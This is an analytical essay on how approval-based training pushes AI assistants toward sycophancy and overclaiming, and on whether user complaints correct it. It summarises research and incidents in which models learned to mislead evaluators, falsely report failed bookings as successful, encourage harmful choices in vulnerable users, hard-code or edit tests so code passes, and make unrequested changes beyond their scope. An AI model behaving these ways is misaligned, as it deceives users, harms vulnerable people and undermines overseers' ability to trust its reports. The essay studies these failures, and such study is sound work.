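The developer could raise approval to 70% by halving the model's mistakes, so that it answers correctly 75% of the time. Approval would also reach 70% if the model made as many mistakes as before but presented them so well that users approved of 60% of them.

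Training reinforces whichever attempts score well, so the outcome depends on what the model can produce. If a bug is beyond the model's ability, none of its attempts will fix it, but some will sound more confident than others or leave out the step that failed. On such tasks, training can only improve how the answers look.

In general, if a share *c* of answers is correct, and users approve of correct answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *w*, the approval rate is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*w*. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds *a* − *w* points of approval, or 0.4 in the example. If *w* rises to 60%, it adds only 0.2, so when wrong answers become more convincing, the assistant also gains less approval from being correct more often. If users can't tell right from wrong, *a* equals *w*, and giving more correct answers doesn't raise approval.

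Making answers look correct raises approval less for strong models, because it only affects wrong answers and strong models give fewer of them. When 95% of answers are correct, raising *w*, the share of wrong answers that users approve, from 40% to 60% increases overall approval by one percentage point.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also exaggerate a slight bias in what people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how biased comparisons lead to biased scores, which then train the model to agree more. A model shifts towards agreement if the agreeable answers it already gives score higher on average than its others.

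Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The usual formula for preference models then scores agreeable answers ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If training is fully carried out, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by *e* to the power of 0.2/β, where β measures how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time will agree 88% of the time.

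Using several raters and keeping only the judgements they share does not necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, and checks for agreement will then miss it.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Two studies from 2024 provide experimental evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing. In one, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after it was trained to win approval.

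In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two preference models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings to train a preference model for this task, so the researchers rewarded the model when a program passed its two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had also relied on a few simple tests.

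Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about texts and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Each model answered 250 randomly chosen questions per task. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They could consult the text and run the programs, but did not know which model they were judging.

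| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Texts, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the preference model for arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

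Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs became harder to read, but they could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas its earlier ones typically failed the first test. In one example, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet only the earlier program failed the evaluator's own tests.

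When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A judge that had not seen the text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the preference models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the text the question was about. The preference models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer either, because the code cut the texts so short that the answer could no longer be worked out in 86% to 88% of cases.

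Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, using a newer model and supplying the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher scores no longer came with fewer correct answers. With the newer model and the texts cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

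Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions, and without human evaluators. The programming result is still untested, though the experiment's code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary training. According to them, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, arguing that human evaluators often lack it too.

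The increase of 24 percentage points in accepted wrong answers is therefore not necessarily typical. But both sets of results fit the formula above. A judge without the text approves of right and wrong answers about equally, so only an answer's appearance can raise its score. When the judge has the text, correct answers can score higher, and the model learned to give them. A user who asks for a summary of a contract because she has no time to read it is closer to the judge without the text, while a programmer who runs the finished code is closer to the judge with it.

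### Training on simulated users

Micah Carroll, who helped write this criticism, also co-led the other 2024 experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. The researchers had a small version of Llama 3 talk to users simulated by another language model. They then trained the Llama model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process with the new version.

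| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| The user describes a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The good experience that follows from trying it | To leave out the risks |
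| The user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, except in some conversations with undecided users. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also developed it.

The false booking is the clearest overclaim in the experiment. It doesn't depend on gullible users, because anyone who can't see the tool fail may thank the assistant for a ticket that doesn't exist. The other cases depend on users who reward bad advice, which many people would not do. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about harmful wishes with a mix of users, most of whom gave good ratings only to sensible advice.

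Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background information about each user. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these vulnerable users suggested that they were dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, but the result also held when the researchers left out such statements.

This behaviour scores highest with such a group of users because it pleases both kinds. It is also hard to detect by sampling. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see an average of two with a vulnerable user, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually than users because the model usually has no information about them, while an assistant with memory of a user's past conversations may have a great deal.

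Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but not reliably, partly because the model could still learn from borderline cases that passed the filter.

The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users probably would not notice this new deception. A traveller with a false confirmation would find out at the airport at the latest, but someone talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

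Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the behaviour.

### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users rewarded what their instructions told them to reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues call the conversations with undecided users unrealistic. They did not use real people because repeated rounds of training would have been expensive and exposing people to such advice could be unethical.

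The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so no simulated traveller found out at the airport that a booking was false and came back to give the assistant a bad rating. Real users do, and a developer that trained on ratings collected a month later would penalise false bookings heavily. The results therefore apply mainly to feedback collected immediately, which is when users give most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers also tried training over up to ten exchanges. Harmful behaviour did not increase much, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

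### Hearts and emojis at Meta

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training on the hearts that real users can attach to replies from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and added its prediction to the reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

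They compared three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The trained versions were more cheerful, and the strongest one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. The model had learned to say goodbye as well as be pleasant because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one.

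The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 1,000 replies in a million receiving a heart to about 1,280. The helpfulness score, from a model trained on experts' preferences, was an average over all replies. Training on reactions to a tiny fraction of replies can therefore change how an assistant talks to everyone.

Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and they gave some hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. But the model that predicted hearts also penalised justified refusals, because users seldom like being refused. Filtering the data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract it. An assistant that admits it could not fix a problem probably gets few hearts too, although they did not test this.

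*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of such signals in Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team explicitly aimed to increase engagement, but it got its main preferences from trained annotators because users' reactions were too noisy even after extensive filtering. It also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples.

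Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. A preference model trained on data from real users rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but people who talked to it engaged slightly less deeply. It also used far more emojis. The team changed the training data and from then on treated figures above 65% as a warning.

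This episode supports relying on users, because their behaviour revealed a fault that was not visible in the score. But the test measured engagement, so it could correct only faults that made the characters less engaging. The researchers could also easily see and count the repeated goodbyes and the emojis, whereas they would have had to check a bug fix to find out that a report of it was false.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

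OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, mainly to improve its personality and helpfulness. In April 2025, it combined several further changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the final version. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

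The update also generally did well on OpenAI's collections of sample tasks. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they did not by themselves block a release.

The only warning came from people whose job was to try out the model. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

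OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

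OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company's longer account on 2 May said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made this worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the internal investigation concluded more definitely that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Neither account describes a version trained without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect.

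OpenAI also promised several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would test for sycophancy before release.
- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality could each block a release, even if A/B tests looked good.
- The impressions of people who try out a model would count for more.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

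### Did users catch the fault or cause it?

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to shape the model, and their choices and daily visits were evidence in favour of releasing it. Repeat use was misleading here in the same way as the quick ratings it is supposed to correct. However, daily return during a short test is a much weaker measure than three-month retention, and the update was withdrawn too soon for anyone to learn how it affected long-term retention.

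Public complaint, however, worked faster than most penalties that customers impose. OpenAI reversed a release to about 500 million weekly users within four days of starting it, although nobody outside the company could force it to. The complaint also had the effects expected of discipline, since the company lost some of its reputation and changed its procedures.

The complaints may not have represented most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users, while people in the A/B test had liked the same model. If one user in 10,000 had complained in public, OpenAI would have faced 50,000 complaints even if everyone else enjoyed the flattery. Another possibility is that many people liked the model for a day and then tired of it, or recognised the flattery only after seeing what ChatGPT had told others. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

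### If the flattery had been subtler

The joke about the cafe spread easily because readers could see at once that the answer was bad. If ChatGPT had been slightly too generous about a reasonable business plan, a screenshot would have proved nothing. Exposing that kind of flattery requires comparing many answers with independent judgements of the same plans, and few users have the time or the data to do that.

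The version that OpenAI restored, known inside the company as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that the last couple of updates had been too flattering and annoying. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. People had used GG for about a month before HH replaced it, without protesting on the scale they later did against HH. After the rollback, GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default until GPT-5 in August.

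Earlier praise from users had also indicated a problem. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company treated these emails as a sign of something new that it should look into. If these users had only clicked thumbs-up, their feedback would have counted in the model's favour.

Some of the people harmed most may have been among the most satisfied for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom had used it for hours every day. These cases do not establish that sycophancy caused the crises, and they are very few among hundreds of millions of users. But harm to so small a group would barely change an average rating or retention figure, or their heavy use would count as success.

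Testing has improved since. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, three years after Anthropic developed one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such tests need to include the kinds of users and conversations the model was trained on, because general tests missed behaviour aimed at 2% of users. A sycophancy test would also not detect an assistant changing 81 to 80 in a shop's test file.

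The commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competition ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

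## Cases in which user complaints led to a correction

Users needed no expertise to make the complaints that led to the GPT-4o rollback, because anyone could see that the answers were absurd. Programmers can catch subtler faults, since they can run the code and compare what the assistant changed with what they asked for. User feedback should therefore be most likely to correct an assistant in programming.

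### Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than programmers asked

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and many programmers used it through the code editor Cursor. On Cursor's forum, they often praised and criticised it in the same post. The user who started the thread *3.7 Sonnet way too good, way too bad* called it one of the best models for code quality, but complained that it did too much on simple tasks. In the user's joking example, the model was asked to update an input and also created new types, added a test route and generated fake data.

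In *Claude 3.7 too eager to code*, users found that Claude 3.7 edited their code when they had only asked a question. In *Claude-3.7 doesn't follow instructions and is too autonomous* (2025), it rewrote a program's log messages even though the user had told it to keep changes to a minimum. A user in *Who is the over-zealous actor* didn't notice unwanted changes until a couple of commits later and spent 40 minutes fixing them.

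These users had noticed the fault but disagreed about who was to blame. Some suspected Cursor, and one reply told a complainant to write better prompts. One user switched the model off for a while. Another ended requests with an instruction in capitals not to write any code, which solved that user's problem but gave Anthropic no feedback. A few forum threads also can't show how many people felt this way.

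Programmers also complained that the model wrote code to pass particular tests. One user said Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept hard-coding the answers for 1, 2 and 3, the cases the tests covered, without solving the general problem.

### What Anthropic already knew

Anthropic had itself described this behaviour in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's testing. After several failed attempts at a real solution, the model sometimes returned the values needed to pass the tests, and sometimes changed the tests to match its code, as the shop owner's assistant did. Anthropic attributed this to reinforcement learning, during which the model had found ways to score well without doing the task properly.

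User testing had missed the fault because it was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after repeated failures. Anthropic found it by running automated classifiers, which sort transcripts by the behaviour they contain, on training records. The company made partial fixes before launch, so it already knew about the fault when users complained about gamed tests.

Users' complaints may still have made a better fix more urgent. But in the system card for the next generation, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic attributes the improvement to closer monitoring, reviewers trained to spot such tricks, new tests and changes to the training tasks.

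### How large was the improvement?

When the new models came out in May 2025, the company stated in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* that both were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invite them. The system card gives average falls of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, based on these rates of gaming:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
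| Selected hard problems, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Selected hard problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Adding up each model's six rates reproduces the 69% fall for Sonnet 4 but gives a fall of only 61% for Opus 4. Anthropic corrects one of Opus 4's rates from 5% to 19% in a footnote. With the old rate, the fall would be 66%, so the published average for Opus 4 was probably calculated before the correction.

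The improvement is large either way, but the first two rows overstate it. Anthropic chose those problems because Sonnet 3.7 had gamed them, so a different model would probably have done better on them even if it gamed tests just as often overall.

The impossible tasks are more informative. Each looked like an ordinary request but had a hidden obstacle, such as a faulty test. In one, the model had to write a program that computes integrals, and the fourth test required 0.152621, although the right answer was about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct program, then added special cases that returned the expected values for all four tests, and reported success. Opus 4 also added a special case, but told the user that the test appeared to be wrong. When the request included an instruction to report faulty tests, Opus 4 left its correct program unchanged and explained the problem.

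The table counts Opus 4's first response as gaming, even though the user who reads it learns what she needs to know. Anthropic's percentages therefore measure only the fall in gaming, which is different from a fall in overclaiming.

Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, and none measures unrequested changes. Its launch page addresses those changes with quotes from customers, such as the coding company Augment Code, which reported "more surgical code edits". This is weak evidence because a developer picks the customers it quotes. Outside researchers have since studied agents that exceed their instructions, but they used different tasks and definitions, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 65%.

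Gaming has become rarer but still happens. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), that model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when told not to. The summary also lists cases in which the model made sweeping changes for a local fix or deleted failing tests instead of repairing them.

### When extra work is a gift

Some customers had liked the behaviour that others complained about. In its prompting guide for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers that they might now have to ask for the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models if they wanted it. For example, it advised those who wanted an impressive dashboard to request as many relevant features as possible.

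Extra work suits a new dashboard because the user can see each addition and delete what she dislikes, and there is no older code to break. But any extra change to the shop's checkout code might alter a price, so the owner has to check every one.

Suppose an assistant's additions take ten minutes to review, and one time in four they save the user an hour of later work. They then save her 15 minutes on average, a net gain of five minutes per task. Once the project is mature, she may want the additions only one time in ten, so they save her six minutes on average but still take ten to review. If she also misses an unwanted change one time in twenty, and it takes 40 minutes to repair, as it did for the Cursor user, she loses another two minutes on average.

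Users see the benefit of extra work when it arrives, but the problems appear during review or several commits later. A user who rates the work immediately, or accepts it without reading it, therefore considers only the benefit. This could explain why people welcome an eager assistant and later resent it. In *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor*, a user had always liked Claude's "go-getter attitude", compared with an OpenAI model that needed coaxing to edit anything, until version 3.7 began to do far more than asked.

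The user also loses control over a decision. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) count an answer to "why is this slow?" as overeager if the agent rewrites the function. The developer wanted a diagnosis, and might have disagreed with it or decided that the fix was not worth making. Cursor's users made this complaint in 2025.

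### How often agents exceed the request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and checked whether they did anything outside the permitted scope, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user had not mentioned. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks. Removing it also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model they compared across products.

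Few users list everything an assistant must leave alone, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. A developer could miss the fault, because Claude Code would have scored perfectly on a test that states the limits in the request.

Evidence on the size of agents' changes is more favourable to the agents. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs in which an agent had solved its task, and used tests to identify which pieces of the new code were needed. About 11% of the pieces were unnecessary. On one widely used set of tasks, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers who originally solved the same problems, and three left more. The agents' changes were longer overall, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation.

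The worst stories from the Cursor forum don't reflect how newer agents usually behave on well-defined tasks. The unneeded code these agents did add still usually changed how the program behaved, so a reviewer cannot safely skip it. When asked to audit their own work, the agents seldom removed anything useful but found only about a third of the unneeded code.

It is less certain how much reviewing time this adds. In the Faros AI records described earlier, review time grew much faster than individual output, but those records cover all the code that teams produced with AI, requested or not.

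Developers have not found a default that suits everyone. A late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from its predecessor. It also offers two opposite sample instructions, one to make Claude act without being asked and one to stop it from changing files until the user clearly asks. Complaints about over-delivery are hard to act on because some users want more of the same behaviour.

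### The bugs of August 2025

In a second case, almost all users wanted the same thing, and their reports clearly helped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. They made its answers worse without anyone having changed the models themselves:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
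- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In the same week, new software for choosing the next word exposed an older bug, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable word.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent.

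The company's own evaluations did not show the decline. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect in a test score. If the routing error affected 0.8% of the questions on a 500-question test where Claude normally scores 70%, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone can move it by four points. The error would not affect a test that bypasses the routing used for customers' requests.

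The reports were confusing because users had different experiences. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so a person whose first request was misrouted could keep getting poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one misrouted message. The word-choice bug could spoil an answer and then not recur when the user sent the same request again. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together the complaints looked like random decline.

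On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

The reports that helped were specific. Anthropic credits users who described particular changes, supplied examples and pointed out patterns across different uses. After tracing the word-choice bug in one model, it noticed matching complaints about another, Claude Opus 3, and removed the faulty software there too. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put remedies in place. This was more than five weeks after the first fault appeared.

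### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | Reason for it | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: Claude Code thinks less by default | Users had complained of long waits | It seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
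| 26 March: it drops old reasoning after an hour's pause, but a bug makes it do so at every later turn | To make resumed sessions faster | It was forgetful and repeated itself | 10 April |
| 16 April: an instruction limits the length of its messages | Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy | Its code got worse | 20 April |

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults. Two unrelated internal experiments had made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and several human and automated reviews had already missed it. Weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the length limit. A 3% drop appeared in one test only after engineers ran a wider set of tests and removed instructions line by line.

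The company thanked users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and wrote that they had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

As in 2025, the faults began at different times and affected different people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw depended on when they had used Claude Code and which features they relied on. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) adds that users had assumed for weeks that the problem was on their end. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

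The first change is the most instructive because Anthropic made it in response to complaints about speed, then corrected it after complaints about quality. The complaints about speed came first because users notice a frozen screen within a minute but take longer to recognise slightly worse code. Anthropic's tests had suggested that the loss of quality would be small. The company told users about the change and made it easy to reverse, but most kept the new default, presumably including many who would have preferred the old one. Anthropic corrected the mistake after 34 days.

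### What made the complaints work

These episodes have several conditions in common. The table removes them one at a time. The cases are invented, and the last column contains predictions:

| Missing condition | Case without it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | A solicitor has an assistant summarise 2,000 pages of emails that nobody else will read | He never learns that it left out the important one, so he has nothing to report |
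| Expert users | A baker has an assistant write an ordering system, which works but stores customers' passwords unprotected | She may complain about the colours, and the developer improves the colours |
| Short delay | An assistant misreads a clause in a lease that matters only when the lease ends in eight years | The complaint concerns a model that the developer withdrew long ago |
| Many users with the same fault | An assistant misunderstands one factory's unusual stock codes | The developer takes a single complaint for normal variation |
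| Public forums | Employees of a bank may not discuss their work outside it | Each blames her own instructions, and nobody assembles the pattern |
| Easy switching | A hospital has built an assistant into its patient records under a five-year contract | Staff notice and complain, but the developer can postpone the repair |

One condition can partly make up for the lack of another. Users didn't need expertise to notice GPT-4o's flattery because it was so obvious. The hospital's staff might still get a quick repair if they could embarrass the developer in public. Checkable results are harder to replace, because without them users have no evidence to post on a forum and no reason to switch.

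The evidence that easy switching led to the correction is the weakest. Some users cancelled in 2026, and one quoted by Fortune remarked that Anthropic had admitted the problem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April, three days before the release. Its account mentions feedback but not cancellations, though a company has little reason to publicise cancellations.

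Users in both of Anthropic's cases could also compare the bad answers with what they remembered of Claude's better work a few weeks earlier. If Claude Code had been forgetful from its first day, many would have assumed that such a tool could do no better. Users of an assistant that has always overclaimed at the same rate have no better period to compare it with.

Anthropic gained nothing from most of these faults. Sending requests to the wrong server neither pleases customers nor saves money, so users only had to find the fault, not make it unprofitable. In the deterrence model, the gain *g* was about zero, so even a tiny penalty was enough. The shorter thinking time is closer to a real test because it also reduces computing, although the company gives faster answers and users' limits as its reasons. In that case, complaints reversed a choice that may have saved the company money. An overclaim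 that raises users' approval is harder to correct through complaints, because the users who would need to complain are rewarding it.

### The faults that are missing from the list

A collection of cases like these will make user complaints look more effective than they are, because it can include only faults that somebody noticed. Suppose an assistant has 100 faults, users notice 20 of them, and their complaints lead the developer to correct 15. The complaints led to corrections for 75% of the known faults, but only 15% of all the faults.

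Some successes are also missing from the published cases. Developers fix many things after a complaint without publishing a report, and may avoid other faults because they expect an outcry. These omissions make users look less effective than they are, but nobody can work out from them how many of the other 80 faults exist.

User testing missed Sonnet 3.7's gaming of tests, even though the results could be checked with little delay, so this behaviour nearly belonged among the hidden cases.

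## Checks that do not depend on the user's own judgement

Anthropic discovered from training records, which its customers could not read, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gamed tests. Other people can also notice what an assistant's user misses. A lawyer can look up the cases her opponent cites, a regulator can demand a company's test results, and a journalist can check an answer about the news against the article it cites. But noticing an overclaim is only the first of the four premises, and it does not penalise the developer until it leads to a fine, a lost sale or a lower score in training.

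### Opponents who look up the citations

Assistants sometimes invent court cases, with named parties, a court and a date. A user may put such a case into a court filing without ever checking it, but somebody else is likely to notice that it is invented. The other side has a strong reason to check, and anyone with access to a legal database can do so in minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave the total as 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026. By 10 October the database listed 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, an increase of about five cases a day. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 cases in the United Kingdom,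 including suspected ones.

Vaquill downloaded the database and counted the American entries:

| US entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Filed by people without a lawyer | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer entries by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a sum of money to pay | 158 |
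| Median sum | $3,000 |
| Lawyer entries that name the AI tool | 117 |

The figures count decisions rather than sanctions, and some decisions record only a warning. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unchallenged, so the figures do not show how often assistants invent cases or how often courts catch them.

A few penalties are severe. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York where the defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply and his next brief each contained another false citation. In February 2026, the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in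 fees and costs.

These penalties fall on the lawyer and the client, not on the company whose assistant invented the cases. The developer often avoids bad publicity too, because four in five of the entries involving lawyers do not name the tool. Courts therefore help with the first premise but do little for the third, because what they discover seldom reaches the developer as feedback on its product.

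Sanctions can still affect developers indirectly if they make lawyers check more. A lawyer who looks up every case before filing will find the invented ones herself, and can then complain or switch to another tool. The median fine is a weak reason to check. If checking a brief takes three hours and her time is worth $200 an hour, it costs her $600, so a $3,000 fine justifies it only if an unchecked brief has more than a 20% chance of leading to one. The risk of losing the case or her licence is a better reason. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

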